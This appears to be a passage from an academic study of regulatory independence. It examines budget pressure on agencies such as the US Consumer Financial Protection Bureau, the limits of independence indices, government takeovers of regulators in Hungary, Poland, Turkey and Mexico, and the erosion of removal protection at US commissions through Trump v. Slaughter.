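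The threat of a budget cut may be enough to influence an agency. If its head expects a decision to lead to a smaller budget, she may soften the decision, and the budget then stays the same. She might reasonably think that keeping 50 inspectors is worth giving way on one merger. The agency has still lost some independence under Hanretty and Koop's definition, but its accounts would not show this.

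Steen Gade's resignation from Denmark's environment agency, one of Hanretty and Koop's examples, suggests that expecting cuts to budget or staff can be enough to make an agency head leave. But Gade had previously sat in parliament for the left-wing Socialist People's Party, so he had other reasons to disagree with the centre-right government.

Whether a budget cut is interference depends on its purpose, not on how many inspectors the agency loses. A government elected to spend less on the environment may cut the agency's budget simply to carry out that policy. It interferes if it uses the budget to change how the agency decides particular cases.

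### Three ways to fund a regulator

Each of the main funding models protects an agency from some kinds of pressure but leaves it open to others.

| Funding model | Main protection | How a government can still squeeze the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation (money voted by parliament) | Ministers need parliament's consent | Grant less than the agency asks for, forbid spending on particular work, or delay the payments |
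| Levy on the regulated industry | The money doesn't come from taxes | Cap the fees, freeze the spending of them, or require permission to hire |
| Transfer from the central bank | No yearly vote | Lower the legal limit, or appoint a head who asks for less |

The executive may try to control an agency's appropriation even after parliament has voted it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered that the White House budget director could control independent agencies' spending and defund "particular activities". A president could use this power to stop a single investigation he dislikes without changing the agency's total budget. Many of these agencies had previously controlled the content of their own budget submissions, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trump's assault on independent agencies endangers us all*. The institute is a think tank that strongly opposes the order.

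An agency's duties can also outgrow its budget. Since 2018 the European Union's data protection law has given national authorities many more complaints and cross-border cases to handle. The law requires each country to give its authority the staff and money it needs, but most authorities have told the European Data Protection Board, the EU body they belong to, that they have too few staff.

Nearly every public body would like more staff, so these complaints alone are weak evidence of budget pressure. But they do suggest that a legal right to adequate resources is hard to enforce. A court can establish whether a minister dismissed a commissioner much more easily than it can decide whether an authority needs 80 investigators or 120.

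Governments can restrict a regulator's spending even when the companies it regulates fund it through a levy. After 2010, several European governments in financial trouble applied general limits on spending and hiring to fee-funded regulators. Portugal's finance ministry used freezes called *cativações*, which stop a public body from spending part of its budget until the ministry releases the money. A regulator that collects €20 million in fees and may spend only €17 million is in much the same position as one whose appropriation has fallen by 15%.

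A finance ministry under pressure from its lenders may freeze a regulator's money without wanting to weaken the regulator, even if the money didn't come from taxpayers. A regulator's fees and spending usually count in the national accounts, so a freeze reduces the official deficit whoever paid the fees. A legal exemption from such freezes would protect regulators better than a levy alone.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

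The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees American lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its director requests what the bureau needs, up to a legal limit, and Congress doesn't vote on the amount each year. Banking Dive reports that Judge Amy Berman Jackson found this arrangement had worked "seamlessly" since 2011, even after 2022, when the Federal Reserve's interest costs exceeded its earnings.

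The arrangement protects the bureau from a hostile Congress, but only if the director wants the money. A 2020 Supreme Court ruling allows the president to dismiss the director at will. In 2025 President Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting head. Vought later told a House committee that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form" and urged lawmakers to reduce its funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

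In July 2025, Congress lowered the limit on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. In November, the Justice Department argued that the bureau couldn't legally request any money, because the statute funds it from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The department took this to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December, calling it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau of funding (Fortune, 2025).

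Two more judges agreed that the CFPB must keep requesting funds from the Federal Reserve. In March 2026, Judge Edward Davila in California issued an order with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). In September, Judge Ann Aiken held that the director has a statutory duty to request funds (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of New York v. Vought*). She also found the attempt to halt the funding unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

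These rulings kept the bureau funded but left the amount largely to the director. Davila's order requires the bureau to request whatever sum the director considers reasonably necessary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*, the bureau received $145 million for the first quarter of 2026, but Vought requested $75.8 million for the second, 48% less.

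The dispute over staff has followed a similar course. The Trump administration had earlier tried to cut up to 90% of the CFPB's workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). In March 2026 the bureau asked to cut its staff from 1,174 to 556. On 19 June an appeals court refused to let it do so immediately but sent the revised plan back to Judge Jackson for reconsideration, as the law firm Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026) explains.

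The bureau had argued that it couldn't afford its existing staff under the new limit and might run out of cash as soon as October. In July its chief financial officer told the court that the bureau now had enough money to keep its staff indefinitely if spending grew no faster than labour costs. He credited savings and staff departures. The shortage may have been real at the time, but because it disappeared within months, the managers who wanted the cuts may also have overstated it.

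Even without mass layoffs, the bureau had shrunk to about 1,100 employees by July, from about 1,750 at the end of the Biden administration, according to Banking Dive. In May it told staff, with few exceptions, to stop working remotely and move to a new headquarters in Washington or lose their jobs. The building has room for about 550 people, almost exactly the number the bureau would have employed under the plan that the courts had blocked.

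Jackson has put the plan on hold until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director, but the hold ends on 3 January 2027 if the Senate has not confirmed one by then. The nominee, Brian Johnson, won committee approval on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). In early December the full Senate had not confirmed him, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was urging senators to do so in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026). All 11 Democrats on the committee back a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*), but a higher limit would not make a reluctant director ask for the money.

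### Why European governments seldom made cuts

The CFPB is an extreme case. *The third force?*, a 2005 paper by the political scientist Mark Thatcher, examined regulators in Britain, France, Germany and Italy from 1990 to 2001. It found that politicians did not use their powers to reduce the agencies' budgets or responsibilities, and did not overturn the agencies' decisions or force members out early.

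He offers two explanations. Politicians may have had other ways to control the agencies, so they didn't need cuts. Or they may have accepted the agencies' autonomy because it was useful to them and interfering would have done them more harm than good. Budgets would be stable in either case, so budget figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

An earlier article on the same four countries complicates this finding. *Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher 2002) concluded that governments rarely used their most visible powers over independent regulatory agencies (IRAs), "with the exception of limiting IRAs' resources", but it also notes that the agencies' budgets had grown. Both can be true if governments gave the agencies small budgets at the start and then let them grow slowly. Looking only for budget cuts would miss this kind of limit.

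Small budgets may have affected what the agencies did. Germany's competition authority received notice of 15,594 mergers between 1990 and 2000 and rejected 37. Thatcher suggests that a lack of resources may have made competition authorities highly selective. He also suggests that they may have settled problems informally or favoured mergers, and that some regulatory work, such as writing rules, may not need many staff.

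Thatcher's findings are good evidence that governments don't routinely punish regulators by cutting their budgets, but they provide little evidence of how regulators fare when money is short. Many of these agencies were new in the 1990s and regulated markets just opened to competition, so governments had good reason to increase their budgets. The data end before the financial crisis, when governments across Europe had to find savings.

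### Measuring budget pressure

Comparing budgets between countries is risky because agencies account for their costs differently. In Thatcher's figures for 2000, Italy's competition authority spent €28.6 million and had 137 staff, or about €209,000 per person. France's spent €1.9 million and had 110 staff, or about €17,000 per person, which was almost certainly too little to cover their salaries. Following one agency over time is usually safer.

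The most useful single figure is probably the real budget per duty, which is

b = B / (P × D)

where B is the budget, P is the price level relative to a base year and D is the number of duties. Suppose an agency's budget rises from €10 million to €11 million while prices rise by 8% and its duties increase from four to five. The real budget per duty falls from €2.5 million to 11/(1.08 × 5), or about €2.04 million, a drop of 19%. A reader who saw only the budget would think that the agency had gained 10%.

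Counting duties is a crude measure of workload, since running a register of companies takes far less work than policing a market. A researcher can instead weight each duty by the staff hours it normally requires, or count complaints and cases.

Another measure is the gap between what an agency requests and what the government grants, as a share of the request. An agency that asks for €25 million and gets €20 million has a gap of 20%. Agencies may ask for too much because they expect ministers to trim their requests, or too little because they have given up hope of getting more. The measure also works only if the agency's head is trying to get the money. At the CFPB, the Federal Reserve pays what the director asks for, so the gap would be zero even in the quarter when the request fell by almost half.

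Unlike budget figures, vacancy rates show whether an agency can fill its posts, but they depend on how many posts the agency is supposed to have. In July 2026, 37% of the CFPB's posts were empty if its proper size is 1,750, but it had about twice as many people as it needed if its proper size is 556. The March plan would have left 53% fewer staff than in March, which is the cut Banking Dive describes, and 68% fewer than at the end of the Biden administration, which is close to the two-thirds that Reuters gives. A government can also eliminate vacancies by abolishing the posts, so researchers should report the number of staff as well.

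Researchers can't tell from these figures why an agency is short of money or people, but the timing of cuts can help. If an agency's budget falls soon after it blocks a merger that ministers wanted, punishment becomes a plausible explanation. Researchers should decide which rulings count as unwelcome before they look at the budgets, for instance by using ministers' public statements. Otherwise they will be tempted to look for an unwelcome ruling that preceded each cut, and they will usually find one if the regulator is busy.

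### Telling punishment from austerity

A budget cut that follows an unwelcome decision may be part of a general effort to save money. The best check is to compare the agency's budget with those of other agencies in the same country, which face the same finance minister and economy.

Suppose a competition authority blocks a merger and its budget then falls by 12%, while the budgets of five other regulators fall by 8% on average. Austerity probably explains the 8%, which leaves four percentage points. If the authority's budget had already been growing one point a year more slowly than the others' before the decision, only three points could be punishment. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

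One episode is weak evidence. Even if ministers distributed the cuts at random, the competition authority would have a one in six chance of getting the largest. A researcher therefore needs many episodes. If the agency that had angered ministers took the largest cut in five out of ten episodes, each with six agencies, the result would be hard to dismiss as chance, because random cuts would produce a pattern at least that strong only about 1.5% of the time.

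The comparison can still understate the pressure. When the government punishes one regulator, others may become more cautious without losing any money. Ministers may also plan a general cut partly because it will hurt a regulator they dislike, and a specialised agency with high salaries may suffer more than a ministry from the same hiring freeze. The comparison also can't detect threats that work, because an agency that gives in makes no unwelcome decision and receives no cut.

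Documents and public statements can sometimes establish motive more directly. At the CFPB, Vought's testimony and Jackson's findings are much stronger evidence of intent than the fall in the budget. Most governments are more discreet, and a finance minister who wants to weaken a regulator during a recession can usually justify the cuts by the recession alone.

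## How governments took over regulators in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Mexico

Since 2010, governments in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Mexico have changed the law to end regulators' terms of office early or to abolish their agencies. This goes further than restricting an agency's budget, which leaves its legal independence in place. Many political scientists treat all four countries as cases of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens democratic checks.

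Research on backsliding has concentrated on ministries and civil servants. Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025), in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State*, found little work on what happens to independent regulators under populist governments. They suggest that regulators may be easier targets than courts or central banks, because hardly anyone outside the industry they regulate would defend them. With so little systematic evidence, applying the standard measures to individual cases is the best way to find out whether they would detect a takeover.

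### Ending a term by replacing the agency

In September 2008 András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner for a six-year term. Parliament could remove him only on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a long failure to do the job, and only with a two-thirds vote. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in April 2010, but none of the listed grounds applied. It adopted a new constitution instead, with a transitional provision that ended the commissioner's term when the constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. A new data protection authority took over Jóri's open cases. The president of the republic appointed its head, Attila Péterfalvi, for nine years on the prime minister's proposal.

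The European Commission took Hungary to court. Hungary had an arguable defence, set out in the Court of Justice's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), case C-288/12. It argued that EU law required a data protection regulator to be independent in its work, and that the new authority took instructions from nobody. It also argued that member states could choose how to organise their regulators, and that replacing a single commissioner with a full authority was a real change. It pointed out that Jóri had said he disagreed with the new model and would not lead it. Finally, Hungary argued that it could not put things right, because reinstating Jóri would mean removing Péterfalvi before his own term ended.

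The court ruled against Hungary in April 2014. It reasoned that a regulator who can lose the job whenever the government reorganises the office may start to do what the government wants without being ordered to, which is incompatible with independence. Hanretty and Koop's definition excludes deference for much the same reason. The court held that a state may change its institutional model but must let the incumbent finish the term. It added that the old and new bodies had essentially identical tasks.

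By then Jóri's original term had less than six months left. Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* said the ruling implied that he should get his job back. He received compensation instead, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

Gilardi's index would hardly have changed. These are the items on the agency's head that the court's account of the two laws makes it possible to score:

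| Item | Law until 2011 | Law from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Head's term | Six years (0.80) | Nine years (1.00) |
| Appointment of head | Parliament (0.50) | Prime minister's proposal (0.00) |
| Dismissal of head | Listed grounds only (0.67) | Listed grounds only (0.67) |

The longer term makes up for much of the loss on appointment, so the total falls by only 0.01. Hanretty and Koop's version leaves appointment out and counts a term of more than six years as strong protection, so on their measure the takeover probably raised the agency's formal independence. Pressure from the Commission then raised it further. According to the Hungarian government's *Parliament passed the amendment of the data protection law*, an amendment of April 2012 narrowed the grounds on which the prime minister could seek the new head's removal. The amendment answered a reasonable objection, but it also made someone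 the prime minister had picked harder to remove.

The dates are no more revealing. Jóri's three and a quarter years in office and his successor's nine-year term together give a turnover rate of 0.16, which is better than the Western European average of 0.19. A researcher who treats the authority as a new agency would start its record in 2012 and leave Jóri out. His departure doesn't count towards political vulnerability either, because it came about 20 months after the change of government.

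### Filling a new body with allies

Fidesz had already replaced the broadcasting regulator. A 2010 law created a five-member Media Council, which parliament would elect by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms. Two-thirds rules usually force parties to agree on candidates, but Fidesz alone held two-thirds of the seats and chose all five members.

Orbán justified his media reforms by saying that the Hungarian media leaned left. His government could also point out that people who design regulators tend to recommend long terms and a high threshold for election.

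The council's first chair, Annamária Szalai, died in 2013. Her successor, Monika Karas, resigned in autumn 2021, about a year before her term was due to end. A parliamentary election was six months away, and the opposition parties had united behind a single candidate for prime minister. Because Karas left early, Fidesz could give the post to András Koltay before the election, for a nine-year term ending in late 2030. If she had served her full term, the next parliament would have chosen her successor.

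From 2010 to early 2026 the council therefore had three chairs, who served about five years each. Its turnover rate is 0.20, and its political vulnerability is zero, because no chair left within six months of the 2014, 2018 or 2022 election. The council scores about 1.28 on Hanretty and Koop's scale, above the average of 1. Karas's resignation is the only political departure in the series, and it affects the score the same way as a routine retirement.

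### Moving powers to a parallel body

Law and Justice won an absolute majority in Poland's lower house in October 2015, but not the larger majority it needed to amend the constitution. That was an obstacle, because the constitution protects the National Broadcasting Council, which had a central role in choosing the people who ran public television and radio. In 2016 parliament created a second body, the National Media Council, which duplicated much of the older council's mandate and received the power to hire and fire at the public broadcasters (Rogers 2025, *Time, Space and Information*). The lower house elects three of its five members and the president appoints two. The lower house's first three choices were sitting Law and Justice members of parliament.

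The party argued that public television had favoured its opponents for years, and that earlier majorities had also put their own people on the Broadcasting Council. Both complaints had some basis. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that cutting the Broadcasting Council out of these appointments was unconstitutional, but the new council kept operating despite the ruling.

The turnover and vulnerability of the Broadcasting Council's chairs would not reveal any of this, because the council lost the power without anyone having to leave. Its terms of office, dismissal rules and constitutional status also stayed the same. The only item on Gilardi's index that might have changed is exclusive competence, which Hanretty and Koop dropped. If a coder decided that the council now shared its field with another public body, Gilardi's total could fall by as much as 0.15.

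### Putting agencies under ministries

In August 2011, two months after winning a third term, the Turkish government issued a decree that allowed ministers to inspect all the activities and transactions of the agencies associated with their ministries. These agencies included the regulators of banking, energy and telecommunications. Parliament had given the cabinet a temporary power to legislate by decree, so the change did not need a separate vote.

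*National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) summarises the political scientist Işık Özel's argument that politicians used nationalism against the agencies, and that a tradition of central control and mutual distrust between politicians and officials made this easier. A minister might answer that voters blame the government when banks fail or electricity prices rise, so it should at least know what the regulators are doing.

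The government went further in July 2018, when Turkey moved to an executive presidency that voters had narrowly approved in a 2017 referendum. The president gained the power to appoint the heads and board members of the main regulators, most of whom the cabinet had previously chosen. Another change removed the central bank governor's five-year term from the bank's law.

The 2011 decree amended a general law on ministries, so someone who coded only the regulators' own statutes would record no change. Even if a more thorough coder cut the score for duties to government from 0.67 to zero, the total on Gilardi's index would fall by only 0.03. Letting one person, rather than the cabinet, choose the head and board would lower the total by less than another 0.02. Neither change required anyone at the regulators to leave.

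The turnover rate does reflect how Turkey's president later used his powers at the central bank. Five governors left between July 2019 and February 2024. The four who took office in that period served for about 14 months on average, a turnover rate of 0.87 a year, close to the 0.93 that Cukierman and colleagues calculated for Argentina. Only one of the five, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, left within six months of an election. He left in June 2023 and immediately became head of the banking regulator.

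### Abolishing agencies with constitutional autonomy

Mexico had written several of its regulators into the constitution, the strongest legal protection available. In late 2024 Congress amended the constitution to abolish seven public bodies, including the competition commission, the telecommunications institute and the institute that enforced freedom of information and data protection. The amendment needed two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of state legislatures, which the governing party, Morena, and its allies had after their landslide in the June 2024 election.

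President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had proposed the abolition that February, before the campaign, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, carried it out. They said the agencies were expensive, duplicated the work of ministries and had served private companies better than the public. Voters knew about the plan and gave its supporters an overwhelming majority, so the government had an unusually clear democratic mandate to weaken regulators.

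The formal index should fall furthest in Mexico, since Gilardi gives zero to any sector that a ministry regulates directly, and a ministry took over the work of the freedom of information institute. But competition and telecommunications went to new commissions within the executive, which kept some technical independence and would still earn a fair number of points. Gilardi's index also has no item for constitutional status, so losing that status does not lower the score.

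Departure dates are even less useful in Mexico. The information institute closed in March 2025, less than six months after Sheinbaum's inauguration, and the competition commission closed that October. It is unclear whether either closure counts as a change of head, because no new head takes over when an agency closes. Andrea Marván led the old competition commission and then the new one, so a researcher who treats the two as one agency would record no departure, even though the agency lost its constitutional autonomy.

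### Interference that no measure records

In 2018, owners close to Fidesz donated nearly 500 Hungarian media titles to one foundation. The competition authority would normally have reviewed a merger of that size, but the government exempted it by issuing a decree that declared it to be of strategic national importance. The decree did not change the authority's statute, budget or leadership.

Mexico's information institute became unable to rule on appeals in April 2023, two years before it closed. It needed five of its seven commissioners to hold a meeting but had only four, because the president had vetoed two appointments and the Senate had not filled the vacancies. Months later, the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four. Its head stayed in office throughout, and its legal protections were as strong as before.

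These may be the more typical cases. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) covers central banks, courts and international organisations as well as regulators. It found that politicians who wanted to curb such bodies often preferred to use the controls they already had, or not to comply, rather than take away formal powers.

A government may also find a regulator it controls useful. Ozel and Aydın's *Competition Agencies in the age of democratic backsliding*, which draws on interviews in Hungary, Mexico and Turkey, describes how populist governments first interfered with competition authorities and then used competition policy to help themselves stay in power. An authority under this kind of control may keep a large budget and extensive legal powers.

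### Who gets a meeting with the regulator

One way to look for this kind of control is to ask the people who deal with the agencies. For *From agents of the people to agents of authority* (2025), Dobbins and Labanino surveyed interest groups, such as patients' associations and clean energy campaigns, in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. More than 400 national groups in energy, healthcare and higher education answered in 2019 and 2020. Populist parties were in power in all the countries except Slovenia.

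In *There are no independent regulators under populist rule*, Labanino and Dobbins compared how often interest groups had met regulators over 12 months with the groups' political access, meaning their contact with governing parties and parliamentary committees. In Czechia, Hungary and Poland, well-connected groups could expect to meet regulators about once a month, while excluded groups could expect one meeting a year at most. In Slovenia, groups met regulators about twice a year whether they were well connected or not. Groups that trained their staff and could offer expertise got more meetings, but political access still made a difference after the analysis allowed for this.

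This evidence is useful because it shows everyday behaviour that can't be learned from statutes or lists of agency heads. A regulator independent of politicians has no obvious reason to see the governing party's friends 12 times as often as its critics.

But the survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether the gap existed before the populists came to power. Polish or Czech regulators may always have preferred well-connected visitors. Groups reported their own contacts, and those on good terms with the government may ask for more meetings. Politicians may also take more interest in groups that regulators consult often, which would reverse the causation. A meeting also does not prove that the regulator did what the visitor wanted.

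The comparison between countries is weaker evidence still. Slovenia is the only country in the sample without a populist government, and it differs from the others in many ways, including its small size. Czechia's democracy had declined only marginally by then, yet its regulators were slightly less open to excluded groups than Poland's. If democratic backsliding caused the gap, Poland should have had the larger one. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that in all three countries with populist governments, access to regulators was correlated with access to the governing parties.

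### EU law as a brake

Rangoni and Thatcher are more optimistic about regulators inside the European Union. They traced every known attempt between 2000 and 2020 to cut the formal powers of telecommunications and electricity regulators, or to add controls over them, in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Such attempts were common. Governments took back control of electricity tariffs when prices rose and protected national telephone companies from decisions that favoured competitors.

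Most of these cuts did not last. Of the 14 that Rangoni and Thatcher list, governments abandoned three at the proposal stage and reversed seven, while the other four were temporary. Over the same period the regulators gained new powers, many of which EU law required.

The European Commission often brought about the reversals. Spain's government had taken over the regulator's power to set tariffs for using the electricity network. The regulator's head complained to the Commission, which began legal proceedings in 2015, and the government returned the power in 2019. France dropped a plan to place a government commissioner inside its telecommunications regulator after the Commission threatened to act, though the regulator and the opposition had also resisted. One official told the researchers that governments were "more concerned with Commission infringement procedures" than with letters from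 the European network of regulators.

In six of the 14 cases, the cut ended after the Commission took or threatened legal action. The other cases are weaker evidence that such action works. Italy's temporary measures expired as planned, and Britain dropped a proposal on media powers because members of parliament objected. Still, the six cases are a good reason to think an outside enforcer can protect a regulator even when parliament could change the regulator's law with a simple majority.

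The study covers changes to the formal rules, including those on budgets and appointments, but not how governments used powers they already had, such as choosing a regulator's head. It also leaves out Hungary and Poland, where governments were more willing to defy EU institutions. The Commission has the most authority over the single market, which includes energy and telecommunications, and much less over the media. For more than a decade it criticised Hungary's media rules without going to court over the Media Council's independence. Krim (2026), in *Democratic Erosion in Central Europe*, concludes that the EU had enough legal instruments but was politically reluctant to use them, and that membership cannot prevent backsliding once a country's own safeguards have weakened.

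EU law also seems to restore regulators' powers more effectively than it reinstates dismissed officials. Spain's electricity regulator regained the power to set network tariffs two decades after losing it. But by the time the EU court ruled on Jóri's case, his term was almost over. In 2013, Spain merged several regulators and used the merger to end the terms of the telecommunications regulator's head and one of its board members. The EU court later ruled that a merger was not a sufficient reason for such dismissals, but by then the new regulator was well established.

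Turkey and Mexico had no comparable constraint. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires it to have a competition authority, and a telecommunications regulator that is independent of the companies it oversees, but doesn't require either body to be independent of the president.

### When captured appointees outlast the government

A clause that stops a government from dismissing a regulator protects whoever holds the post. Ennser-Jedenastik found that strong laws seemed to keep new governments from driving out agency heads with ties to the opposition, as the designers of such laws intend. But if the previous government filled the agency with loyalists, the same clause lets its party keep control of the agency for years after losing power.

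Donald Tusk's coalition faced this problem when it took office in Poland in December 2023. The National Media Council, whose members' terms ran until 2028, claimed the sole right to replace the heads of public television and radio, who had been loyal to Law and Justice. Changing the law required the signature of President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government. The culture minister dismissed the broadcasters' managers anyway, acting for the state as owner of the companies. Krim describes how, after a presidential veto, the government put the companies into liquidation, a procedure for winding up firms, and this kept them on air under managers it had chosen.

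Tusk's minister used company law to bypass the National Media Council, which Law and Justice had created to bypass another council. The government argued that the National Media Council had no right to its power, since the Constitutional Tribunal had said so in 2016. The argument was respectable, but some human rights lawyers who had condemned the old broadcasters had doubts about using company law to get round an act of parliament.

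The Broadcasting Council was harder to change. Its chair, Maciej Świrski, whom the previous majority had appointed to the council until 2028, withheld licence-fee money from the broadcasters in liquidation. In July 2025 the lower house voted to send him for trial before a special court for senior officials. The council then replaced him as chair with another member appointed under the previous majority. This would count as a change of head in the turnover rate, although the same people still controlled the agency. A candidate backed by Law and Justice had won the presidency in June 2025, so an opponent of the government would still hold the veto.

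On 12 April 2026 Hungary's Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, and won a majority large enough to amend the constitution. On 23 June parliament passed a new media law by 145 votes to 39, with the support of one opposition party, the far-right Mi Hazánk, according to Népszava's *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés a médiatörvény módosítását, csak a Fidesz-KDNP képviselői nem támogatták* (2026).

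Four days later the law ended the terms of Koltay and all the other members of the Media Council (HVG, *Szombaton megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása*, 2026). Koltay also headed the wider media and communications authority. On 1 July Magyar announced his dismissal from that post too, describing it as a step towards independent public media (Népszava, *Felmentik az NMHH elnökét*, 2026). In September parliament elected six new members and a new chair, Gábor Polyák (Euronews, *Gábor Polyák przewodniczącym węgierskiej Rady Mediów*, 2026). Polyák, a media law scholar, had argued that the old council's independence existed only on paper.

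### Interference or repair?

Koltay's removal came within three months of an election, so it counts towards political vulnerability. The Media Council's vulnerability figure rises from zero to 0.25, and its score on Hanretty and Koop's scale drops from about 1.28 to 0.39. By this measure, the council was more independent than most Western European regulators while one party picked all its members, and it became politically vulnerable only when another government replaced them. The measure does not count Jóri's removal, which the EU's highest court condemned.

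In both removals, a party with a two-thirds majority changed the law to end a term that it could not otherwise have lawfully ended. In the Jóri case, the court held that a reorganisation cannot justify cutting a term short. Its reasoning did not depend on how good the new institution was, because it was concerned with how other regulators would behave after seeing this happen. Hungarian regulators have now seen two governments do this, and they might well conclude that they will keep their jobs only as long as the government stays in power.

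Magyar's government has a strong reply. EU law protects a regulator's term so that the regulator can be independent, and a council that one party had filled entirely was not independent. The government could also hardly wait for Koltay's term to end, since it would have outlasted the parliament elected in 2026. And the prospect of removal gives a party that expects to lose an election less reason to install loyalists beforehand, as Fidesz did in 2021.

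Perhaps the most useful evidence of whether a government is taking over an agency or repairing it is how it fills vacancies there. In 2012 Orbán's government gained control by moving the choice of data protection regulator from parliament to the prime minister. A government that removes its predecessor's appointees but gives up some of its own say over their replacements is more likely to be repairing the agency.

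Hungary's 2026 reform only partly passes that test. The law gives the governing and opposition sides equal representation on a new supervisory body for the public broadcasters. In *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia, de pár politikai kinevezett mindent felülírhat*, Serdült (2026) says the draft follows European practice in many respects, including open competitions for senior posts, but warns that a few political appointees could override the rest. In *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája*, Portfolio (2026) accepts that the lack of independence was a long-standing problem, but criticises the speed of the reform and says the bill kept loopholes that had caused trouble before.

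There was also a dispute over who could nominate members of the Media Council. The national association of journalists had no place on the nominating body, and in HVG's *Elmondta a Tisza, miért maradt ki a MÚOSZ a Médiatanács tagjait jelölő testületből* (2026), Tisza said the law required this. That may be accurate, but Tisza had amended the law a month earlier. With its majority, the party could also have filled every seat without opposition votes, as Fidesz had done.

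Governments that inherit captured institutions have an incentive to keep the extra powers that come with them. Rogers cites a finding that nearly 90% of democracies that began to recover after 1994 had not returned to their earlier level within five years. It is too early to say whether Hungary will be among them. There would be better evidence of independence if Polyák's council ruled against the government and the government did not try to punish it, or if the council kept its members after Tisza lost power.

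Researchers who use departure dates could at least record how each head got the job, whether the removal followed the law in force when the term began, and who chose the successor. Those facts would not settle every case. Tusk's government had a plausible legal argument but used a doubtful method, and people who agree on the facts still disagree about whether it repaired Poland's public media or took them over.

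## The loss of removal protection at United States commissions

Governments in Hungary and Mexico changed the law to get rid of regulators they could not dismiss, but in the United States, President Donald Trump dismissed commissioners while a statute still protected them. He removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, and the Supreme Court did not strike down their protection until 29 June 2026. The statute stayed the same for those 15 months, so this is a good test of whether a measure based on statutes can detect a loss of independence.

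### Ninety years of protection

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describe how President Franklin Roosevelt tested that clause. He asked William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner whom his predecessor had appointed, to resign. Humphrey refused, so Roosevelt dismissed him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

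In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that presidents could dismiss executive officials at will, but it reasoned that the FTC was different because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection from removal, and later presidents mostly respected it.

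Custom protected some commissions whose statutes had no removal protection clause. Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in a concurring opinion that the statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission don't mention removal. Both commissions had still generally been independent in practice.

The 1935 precedent was already weak by 2025. In 2010 the court had rejected a double layer of removal protection at an accounting regulator, and in 2020 it had refused to let Congress protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal. A president who dismissed a commissioner in 2025 would be breaking the statute, but he would have good reason to expect the court to side with him.

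### The dismissals of 2025

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), that requires independent agencies to send significant regulations to a White House office for review before publishing them. Their chairs must regularly consult White House officials about priorities, and each agency must have a White House liaison. No federal employee may advance an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

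The order ended these agencies' exemption from White House review of new rules without changing any agency's statute. It may have reduced their independence as much as the dismissals did. Selin's survey evidence linked lower White House influence to protection from review, not to limits on removal.

The FTC had three Democratic and two Republican members when Trump took office. He immediately made one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, its chair, as the law allows. The previous chair, Lina Khan, followed custom by resigning from the commission a few weeks later. In March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018, and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

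Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and Slaughter continued the case. Members of at least eight agencies went to court over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Because the 1935 precedent still bound them, lower courts ordered the reinstatement of Slaughter and of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board.

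The Supreme Court suspended the order on Wilcox in May 2025, saying the government was likely to show that the labour board exercised "considerable executive power". The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported that the justices did not overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, and that an appeals court therefore still thought it had to keep Slaughter in office. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* order of 22 September then let Trump remove her while the case continued. Slaughter was out of office for the next nine months, even though a statute, a unanimous precedent and a district court judgment were in her favour.

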